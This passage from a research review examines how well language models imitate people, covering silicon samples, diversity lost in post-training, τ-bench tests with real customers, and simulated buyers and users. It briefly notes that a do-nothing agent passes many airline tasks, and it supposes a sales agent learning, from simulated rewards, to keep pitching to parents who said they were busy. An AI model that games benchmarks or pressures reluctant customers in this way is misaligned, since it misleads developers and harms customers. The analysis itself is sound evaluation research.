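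In Hu and colleagues' ranking, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is post-trained and scored 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9. This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, but Hu and colleagues tested the two kinds of model differently. They asked the post-trained models to write down percentages, and read the base models' probabilities for each answer directly. When they also read the post-trained models' probabilities directly, the scores fell sharply, often to far below zero. Assistants are therefore much better at estimating how a group will answer than at answering as one of its members, which is what they have to do when researchers build a silicon sample one answer at a time.

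Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on each question. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed and lowered it where they were most divided. On a yes-or-no question, it neither helps nor hurts when people split roughly 76% to 24%. In a statistical breakdown of the average effect, less spread-out predictions lowered the score by 1.74 points and other changes raised it by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better.

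### Training text, correct answers and raters

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of variety in Olmo 3, whose developers publish the model after every training stage. It measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning from example answers, all of which came from two other models. The ordinary assistant, whose examples came from more sources, lost 38% at that stage and another 23% while learning from preference data. A version that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards kept 93%.

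Most of the loss therefore comes from the example text, which is much more uniform than the text a base model learns from. The loss is also easy to overlook, because the post-trained models kept making the same points while their wording stayed as varied as before or became more so.

Variety is not the same as likeness to people, but SimBench includes scores for an earlier Olmo model at each stage:

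| Olmo 2, SimBench score | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After example answers | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After preference data | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

Training on example answers lowered the score at every model size. Part of that drop may come from the switch to written percentages, but the three post-trained rows can be compared with each other. Training on preference data raised the score for the two larger models and lowered it for the smallest, and reinforcement learning changed the scores little.

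This makes rewards for correct answers an unlikely cause of the general loss. They could still explain why models become too rational in particular tasks. Reasoning models fitted people slightly worse than instruction-tuned ones in Psych-201, and reasoning tasks were among those where the fit worsened most. But Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* that reasoning can make models more like people.

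In a game used by Guiomar and colleagues, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players test buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then name the biased one. The 46 people who finished the experiment were right in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for a perfect player. Eight models played with little reasoning and again with a lot. With more reasoning, they did better and played more like people on most of the study's measures of strategy, such as how well a player remembers earlier rounds.

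People are good at this game, so a model that improves at it will tend to become more humanlike. Even then, people and models made different errors. People were good at choosing which button to test, losing 1.5 percentage points against a perfect player, but worse at drawing conclusions from what they saw, losing 5.8 points. Reasoning models lost 5.1 points through their choice of tests and 2.9 through their conclusions. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) distinguishes models that find the best move from models that reproduce what people do, and cites Guiomar and colleagues' result as the opposite of Binz and colleagues' finding. But the two studies measured different things, since Guiomar and colleagues varied how long a model reasons before it answers, while Binz and colleagues scored a model's predictions after reasoning training, without letting it reason first.

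Raters who prefer agreeable replies are the most intuitive cause, and the least tested. Shapira and colleagues explain how it would work. In the standard method, training on ratings multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by a factor that depends on the rating:

*new probability ∝ old probability × exp(rating / β)*

β sets how closely the model has to stay to its base version. Suppose a base model playing a negotiator is equally likely to compromise or to threaten to walk out, and raters give the compromise a score of 1 and the threat a score of 0. With β = 0.5, training makes the compromise about seven times as likely as the threat, raising its probability from 50% to 88%. The simulated negotiator becomes more agreeable and more predictable at once, so these two causes are hard to separate in the data.

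Some indirect evidence supports this account. On SimBench, even the best models were very bad at predicting how people answer questions about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies, and often did worse than guessing an even split across the answer options. Raters would probably dislike such answers, but the writers of example answers would avoid them too. The models were just as bad at predicting which jokes people find funny, which has little to do with approval. A proper test would train one base model on ratings from different kinds of raters, and none of these studies did that.

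### Persona prompts and training on human choices

The easiest repair, a better persona prompt, did not solve the problem in two studies. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. This had almost no effect on predictions (*d* from −0.02 to 0.02), even in experiments on child development, where age clearly matters. Shapira and colleagues told the models that the player was selfish or emotional, and base models still won more than 90% of comparisons. A persona prompt may still improve the average of a whole population, which Binz and colleagues did not test. They also did not have the long interviews that Gallup's panel members gave.

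Retraining works better. The year before, many of the same researchers had built Centaur by training the base model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a predecessor of Psych-201 with 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. The model learned only from the participants' responses, whether right or wrong. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur as a model that can predict behaviour in any experiment expressible in words.

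For participants it had not seen, Centaur lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.58 to 0.44, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' own specialized models. The typical probability it gave to a person's real choice therefore rose from 56% to 64%. That gain of eight points corresponds to a *d* of 0.20, so the *d* of 0.11 lost to instruction tuning may be worth very roughly four points. In the 2026 study, Centaur also beat its base model on tasks outside its training data, by an average *d* of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Post-training on human behaviour can therefore make a model more humanlike.

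Tests of Centaur by other groups gave mixed results. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, examined how players approached three tasks, for instance whether they switched after a loss. Centaur differed from people by 0.44 standard deviations on average, and three leading commercial models by 1.07 to 1.65. (Rmus also worked on Centaur.) On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, its base model 1.2, and the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama model 16.6, though the assistant had the advantage of writing down percentages. Centaur did better than the assistant on questions that divide people and worse on those where they agree. Centaur performed near chance in Guiomar and colleagues' button game, no better than comparable Llama models.

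*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of Centaur, may help to explain this unevenness. It argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because the model offers no account of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A company can simulate customers without a theory of the mind, but without one it is hard to predict which new situations the model will get right. Centaur also learned mainly from choices in experiments, often a single key press, so its results are little evidence of how well it would play a customer in a long conversation.

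## A customer-service test repeated with real customers

A conversation is harder to simulate than a single choice, because every message affects what the other side does next. If a customer leaves out her order number, the agent has to ask for it or look it up, whereas the agent's job is easier if she supplies everything at once. The customer-service test τ-bench relies on a simulated customer to respond as a real one would. Two research groups have repeated the test with real people as the customers.

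### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses an online shop and an airline that exist only as databases. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent uses tools to look up and change records, for instance to return items from a delivered order. It must follow a written policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order.

In one of the 115 shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The test runs as follows:

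1. A language model (originally GPT-4) reads these instructions, which the agent can't see, and writes Mei's first message.
2. The agent replies to Mei or uses a tool. Mei sees the replies but not what the tools return.
3. The two continue until the model playing Mei ends the conversation or the agent has taken 30 actions.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct version and searches the agent's messages for the amounts Mei asked for.

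The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. To pass, it has to return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention both the $54.04 refund for the bottle and the $41.64 that the exchanges would save.

This scoring works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every shop task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous instructions. As a result, the simulated customer has a firm preference wherever it affects the outcome, whereas many real customers haven't decided in advance on details such as whether they want a refund paid to a gift card.

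Yao and colleagues also measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of *k* attempts. If *c* out of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

*pass^k = (number of ways to pick k of the c successes) / (number of ways to pick k of the n attempts)*

If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. The simulated customer cost 23 cents per conversation.

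Newer tests in the same family still use simulated customers. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ask a coding agent to build a complete customer-service agent for a business, then test that agent on simulated users. The customer-service agents built by the best coding agent passed 23.9% of these simulations.

### People in the customer's place

The 451 people whom Zhou and colleagues recruited read the same instructions as the simulated customers and chatted with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants covered all 165 shop and airline tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. GPT-4o, one of the 31 models that played the customer, wrote quite differently from the participants:

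| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, zip code and order number, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and zip code in full sentences, said immediately that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the order, the item and the refund method in a single message. It needed three messages to finish the task, and the participant needed eight.

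Other models also gave information early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

Simulated customers were also more accommodating when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent pointed out that a reservation was not for the trip the customer had described. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it.

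The evidence that simulated customers show less frustration is weaker than the evidence on politeness. Zhou and colleagues found less accusatory language from simulated customers, but on the 50-task subset, words for emotions such as annoyance appeared in 1.3% of messages from both people and GPT-5-mini. The researchers matched words from lists, so they would have missed the annoyance in a curt "No". They also counted all messages, not just those that followed an error.

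The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with that rate would expect about 22 failures per hundred conversations with people, but would get about 36.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode", because they give information early, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and don't get impatient. This is plausible, but the study did not vary these habits one at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes.

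Newer models can be too helpful in other ways. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a different group, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, had models play people who wanted an agent to build software or design something. GPT-5.6 Terra put code into its messages 3.46 times as often as the real users did. One real user complained that his video-game overlay was not updating. When Terra played him, it told the agent which line of its program was wrong and how to fix it.

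### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues use the User-Sim Index to summarize how closely a model resembles the participants. The index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100.

Four of the scores compare behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how she asks for and gives clarification, and how she reacts to errors. Each is an average over several measures such as those in the table above. The score for one measure is

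*100 × 2 × (smaller of the two values) / (simulated value + human value)*

For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48, and for its short messages it gives 7.

The fifth score compares success rates. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and find the absolute gap between simulated and human success at each level. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, with more weight given to levels with more tasks, and the score is 100 × (1 − calibration error). Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With simulated customers, the agent solves 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. With people, it solves 70% and 40%. Its overall success rate is 55% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.20.

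The sixth score compares the ratings that simulated and real customers gave the agent in a survey. It is 100 × (1 − average difference), with all answers rescaled from 0 to 1.

| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
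| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, but it was still well below the human score. More capable models did not reliably score higher. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.0.

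The index is a poor guide to how accurately a simulation reproduces the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the participants' success rates as closely as one group of participants matched another, but it has one of the lowest indices because it didn't write like them. GPT-5.1 has one of the highest indices and twice Claude's calibration error. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately. The calibration error is the relevant measure for a developer who wants to know how often her agent will fail, and the style score is the relevant one for studying how customers phrase their complaints.

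The behavioural scores can also miss serious faults, because measures that describe a whole population can stay the same while individual users ask for the wrong thing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately spoiled simulated users in ten ways, for instance by telling them to approve broken work, pursue a different goal or switch languages. The behavioural part of the index did not reliably drop for any of these faults. Three other sets of measures each detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had also chosen the faults.

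### Kinder ratings

After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey about the agent, and models rated the same conversations. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail. When asked whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1 answered more favourably than people by an average of 1.11 steps, over half the length of the scale. It also rated its willingness to use the agent again 0.83 steps higher than people did, on a five-point scale, and gave a higher overall score. But it rated the agent slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 steps, on whether it had completed the task.

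Part of the difference may come from the chat interface, which showed the agent's intermediate steps. Some participants found this wordy, but the extra text is unlikely to be a problem for a model.

Simulated users can also be too lenient about results. In an example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, while the other delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". Comparing agents by such reactions would miss the difference.

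τ-bench's automatic check does not agree well with people either. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed, and considered it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that it passed. A customer who happily accepts a different lamp from the one in the instructions leaves the database in the wrong state, so the check counts a satisfied customer as a failure.

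### Harder tasks and other dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also put people in the customer's place, but they compared different groups. They recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, each in three age groups, and younger adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the nine groups had about 40 members. Each participant did four of 18 shop tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

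Some of the behavioural findings match. Simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. But here they were hardly more verbose, with 13.4 words per message compared with 12.6 for speakers of Standard American English.

Before they involved people, Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 shop tasks with the same agent and four different models as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may have seen τ-bench in its training data, so the way it plays a customer may not explain the whole difference. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), which covers other tasks, a GPT-4.1 agent's success rate ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% across four simulators. Differences this large can exceed the difference between two versions of an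 agent, so a developer who changes the simulator between tests may mistake its effect for an improvement in the agent.

To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how often the agent succeeded in five conversations with a simulated customer. With Americans, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and in 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

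Chance probably explains some of the pessimism. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row in about one case out of six, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably possible with simulated customers too, and would have looked easier in a second set of five conversations. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulation with a slightly different prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level.

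The optimism about moderately difficult tasks is harder to explain in this way. The agent solved about 68% of all shop tasks with simulated customers, so in a second set of simulated conversations it would probably have solved slightly more than 60% of these tasks, which would have widened the gap.

How much easier simulated customers are than real ones also depends on who the real customers are. On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of conversations with simulated customers, 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was therefore right on average for Standard American English speakers, but too optimistic by more than ten points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Even for the Standard American English speakers, its calibration error across the difficulty levels was 11.7 percentage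 points, compared with 20.3 for the other group.

The difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%), although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for these speakers, for example by exchanging an item for the wrong variant. But the study doesn't show which features of their messages caused this, and it can't separate the effects of race and dialect because the groups differed in both. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2% and did not differ significantly from those of young Americans.

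Simulated customers therefore make tests easier only in some cases. They do so for most general-purpose models in Zhou and colleagues' average, and for some tasks and some customers in Seshadri and colleagues' study. A developer can't correct for this by subtracting ten points from every result, because the average for speakers of Standard American English is already accurate.

### Role-play, scoring and the choice of agent

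All these customers were playing a role, which can distort the comparison in both directions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. Some of these human errors are realistic, since real customers also misunderstand questions and answer only half of them. But a participant can also misread the instructions and choose the wrong keyboard, whereas a real customer knows which keyboard she wants. If participants often made such mistakes, the agent would do better with real customers than these studies suggest.

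On the other hand, nobody in the studies had paid for a broken air purifier. Real customers have money at stake and probably lose patience sooner. Zhou and colleagues may also have removed some difficult customers from their data when they had GPT-5 discard conversations in which the participant played the role badly or filled in the survey carelessly. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had considered acceptable. If the conversations rejected this way tended to be the messiest, the remaining participants were more cooperative than the original group.

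The benchmark has flaws too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, because the correct final database in those tasks is the same as the initial one. That is about 26 of the 165 tasks. In many of them, the agent is supposed to refuse a request that the policy forbids. The successor, τ²-bench, also has many tasks that call for a refusal, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies these as the tasks where scoring the outcome and scoring the agent's behaviour give different results. The flaw affects tests with real and simulated customers alike, so it distorts the success rates more than the comparison between the two groups.

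Each study also had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their simulation with a second agent and found a similar ranking of the simulators, but collected no new human conversations. Neither study can therefore show whether testing with simulated customers would identify the better of two agents.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used six simulators to rank nine agents by simulated users' reactions, and compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The best simulator for this purpose agreed with real users on which agent ranked higher in about 30 of the 36 pairs. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like the real users but agreed on only about 26 pairs. A model labelled the reactions in both rankings, so the real-user ranking is not a perfect standard.

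### Attempts at repair

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini simulate customers more realistically by telling it how real customers behave. In a persona prompt used on 50 tasks, they instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
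| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the model less polite and slightly slower to give information, as intended. But it also doubled the model's expressions of uncertainty, which had already been about as frequent as people's. The model used fewer emotional words, although it had been instructed to show frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose. Only one prompt was tested on one model, so a better prompt might still work. But a list of known differences is evidently not enough to write one.

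When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated customer only to use fewer polite words, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave the simulated customer a name and city from a particular country, the error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. Because the prompts also moved tasks between difficulty levels, some of these changes may be noise.

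Prompting was also not enough to make simulated users write like real ones in a study of people searching for information. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, while real searchers wrote 12.8. Prompts that asked for terse messages, or gave examples of them, changed statistics like message length, but a program trained to tell simulated sessions from real ones still did so easily. Changing the model's weights closed the gap between simulated and real sessions.

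Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, went further and trained a model, UserLM, only to play users. Given a summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, UserLM learned to write the user's next message or end the conversation, whereas an assistant learns to write the reply. They trained it on 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. It worked better when they started from a base model than from an assistant, which fits the evidence that post-training makes models less like people.

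UserLM was much better at staying in the user's role than assistant models were. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM. Larger assistant models were not better at playing the user. GPT-4o mini, for example, stayed in the role twice as often as GPT-4o.

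A GPT-4o assistant also scored lower on mathematics and programming tasks when UserLM played the user (57.4%) than when GPT-4o did (74.6%). Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they did not have people do the same tasks, so it could be too low.

On τ-bench, the lower scores do seem to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM and three other models trained to play characters or imitate people. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with real customers, and the researchers think this is because the models could not follow the complicated instructions. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It also put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did. UserLM's User-Sim Index was 62.0, and the best of the four scored 67.2, which was lower than an ordinary GPT-4o. UserLM had learned from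 people pursuing their own goals, which is probably poor preparation for playing an assigned customer such as Mei Davis.

Another option is to combine simulators that make different mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks, and took first steps towards closing it with such combinations.

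Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tested several repairs to simulated customers against 483 of Zhou and colleagues' human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. They found that making the simulated customer more humanlike could move the agent's success rate further from that figure. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer and no persona, the rate was off by 21 points. Optimizing persona prompts for realism made the customer look more natural but increased the error to 34 points. UserLM, tested separately, was off by 39 points.

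Their own method, CUE, learns from differences between what real users wrote and what models would have written in their place. It then turns a real person's conversation into written instructions for the model that plays that person. CUE reduced Gemini's error from 21 points to 12. GPT-5.4 mini was off by 9 points with or without it, and the error of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 21 points to 35.

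## Simulated customers under pressure and in disagreement

The people who played τ-bench customers had instructions to return an item or change a flight, so they couldn't give up because it wasn't worth the trouble. Real customers often do, and a test with role-players can't show whether simulated customers lose interest as real ones do. Two 2026 studies instead use records of people pursuing their own aims. One covers customers a sales agent was trying to persuade, and the other covers users whose chatbot had just agreed or disagreed with them.

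### Customers who decide not to buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) analysed 2,790 conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for their adult child, and the seller was an AI agent. Payment records show that 793 conversations led to a purchase. Chen cut these off at the moment of payment so later messages couldn't reveal the outcome.

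Simulated customers have decision fidelity if they move towards or away from a decision as real customers do. Chen measured it as follows:

1. Chen stopped a real conversation just before one of the customer's messages, about 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through.
2. A Claude model read the conversation up to that point and a profile of the family, and wrote the customer's next message.
3. An AI judge assigned both the real and the simulated message to a stage: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
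4. Chen subtracted the real score from the simulated one, averaged the differences within each conversation, and compared buyers with non-buyers.

In 374 conversations, simulated customers were on average 0.40 stages too close to buying when the real customer never bought, and 0.09 stages too close when the real customer did. The difference between these errors, 0.30, is Chen's main measure, the outcome-conditioned contrast.

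Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages were resisting, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The share that were considering was 21.9% in the real messages and 40.1% in the simulated ones. The share at the deciding stage was 4.3% in both, so the model did not invent sales, but it often replaced a refusal with interest. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?", and another parent's "No need" became "Tell me about it".

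The figure of 0.09 understates the error for buyers because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. Simulated buyers were 0.20 stages too keen early in the conversation, 0.28 too keen in the middle and 0.20 too reluctant near the end. For non-buyers, the error grew from 0.25 to 0.50 stages.

Even a perfect simulation would show some contrast between buyers and non-buyers. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One then writes "Busy" and never buys, and the other asks about the price and pays. Nothing in the conversations distinguishes the two parents, so a perfect simulator would write each message half the time. On average, its messages would seem too keen for the non-buyer and too reluctant for the buyer. No accurate simulator can reach the zero contrast that Chen treats as the mark of a faithful simulator if the customer's next message gives new information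 about whether she will buy.

The average error across both groups is better evidence of a fault in the simulator. A perfect simulator would have an average error near zero, but Chen's simulated customers were on average 0.24 stages too keen.

This also affects how to interpret Chen's attempt to fix the problem by telling the model that real parents are not always interested, and that it could stall, be impatient or not answer. On average, the model went from 0.24 stages too keen to 0.04 too reluctant, and simulated non-buyers resisted at close to the real rate. But the model was now 0.10 stages too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 too reluctant for buyers, so the contrast between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the instruction merely moved the error from non-buyers to buyers. However, a perfect simulator would also produce small errors in opposite directions, so the instruction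 may have worked better than Chen thinks. Settling this would require measuring how well the conversation so far predicts a purchase.

The contrast was similar when a DeepSeek model played the customer or did the judging. But no human checked the judge's labels, and a judge might mistake a curt message for a refusal. All the data come from one service in one country. The study also can't measure silence, because Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had written one.

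### What a sales agent would learn from them

Chen sorted 595 of the comparisons by what the agent had just done:

| Agent's last move | Considering: real | Considering: simulated | Resisting: real | Resisting: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |
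| Answer to an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 29.8% |
| Reassurance | 13.4% | 14.9% | 40.3% | 29.9% |

After a pitch, simulated customers deliberated 75% of the time and real customers 45%. This comparison pools buyers and non-buyers, so it largely avoids the problem with contrasting the two groups.

Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever a customer considers the offer. With real customers, pitching and pushing to close earn the reward about equally often (45% and 41%). With simulated customers, pitching earns it 23 percentage points more often than pushing to close, so the agent would learn to pitch more, even to parents who have said they are busy. A developer who evaluates the agent only on simulated customers would overestimate how much interest the agent generates and learn little about whether it notices when someone wants to leave.

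Chen did not train an agent, so this is a prediction. The distortion might be smaller if the reward depended on completed sales, because simulated non-buyers were no more likely than real ones to reach the deciding stage. Chen also argues that simulated customers go wrong mainly after pressure tactics. The figures for considering fit this claim, but resistance was 8.2 points too low after a neutral question, the same as after a push to close.

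Whether simulated people are too easy or too hard to persuade depends on the model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight models played the posters and judged replies, half of which had persuaded the real poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, and GLM-4.7 only about a third. All eight models matched the real posters' verdicts only slightly more often than chance.

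### Users who disagree with a chatbot

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied how people respond when a chatbot takes a stance on something they have said. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT chats. Huang used AI models to find 855 replies in which the assistant challenged a position the user had stated, and 922 in which it endorsed one. GPT-6 Luna read each conversation up to that reply and wrote the user's next message. An AI judge then decided whether each real and simulated message pushed back, for instance by disputing the assistant's reply or insisting on the user's position.

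Among those who replied, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. The stance gap compares how much each of them responds to the assistant's stance:

*stance gap = (simulated pushback after challenges − after endorsements) − (real pushback after challenges − after endorsements)*

*(27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points*

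The stance gap measures effect fidelity. A simulated user who pushed back ten points too often in both situations would have a gap of zero, because the excess cancels out. Luna also lacks level fidelity, since it pushed back about 13 points too often on average.

Luna responded much more to whether the assistant was right. An AI judge rated the assistant's position in each conversation, with these results:

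| The assistant | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row is the strangest, because the user Luna was playing had made the incorrect claim. One user argued that, for an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever and the hole evaporates in finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user restated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, objected that the infinite time is only an artefact of the coordinate system, which refutes the user's own claim. According to an AI model's review of 20 such conversations, Luna corrected its own character in ten, and none of the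 real users corrected themselves.

So Luna behaved like an expert checking facts. Huang compares this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty well-informed people have imagining what it is like not to know something. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for simulated search queries that draw on knowledge of the answer.

Excess knowledge is easiest to measure in a school test. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) draws on 2,359 Norwegian pupils' answers to reading comprehension questions. About half of the pupils served as the baseline, and they got 68.7% right on average. When told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who sometimes makes mistakes, six models got between 95.6% and 98.5% right. Random guessing got only 37.8% right, but the spread of its scores was closer to the pupils' than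 any model's was.

### Over-informed and over-agreeable

Luna was not typical of the five simulators that Huang tested:

| Simulated user | Pushback after challenges | Pushback after endorsements | Stance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |

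Four of the five models pushed back more than people did, and Haiku pushed back less. Sol, Sonnet and Opus reacted to the assistant's stance about as much as people did, but they also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong.

Being over-informed is therefore a different fault from being over-agreeable. Simulated customers in τ-bench and in Chen's study were too quick to agree with the agent, while most of Huang's simulated users were too quick to object. Prompting for more resistance might help with the customers, but it would make Sonnet even less realistic.

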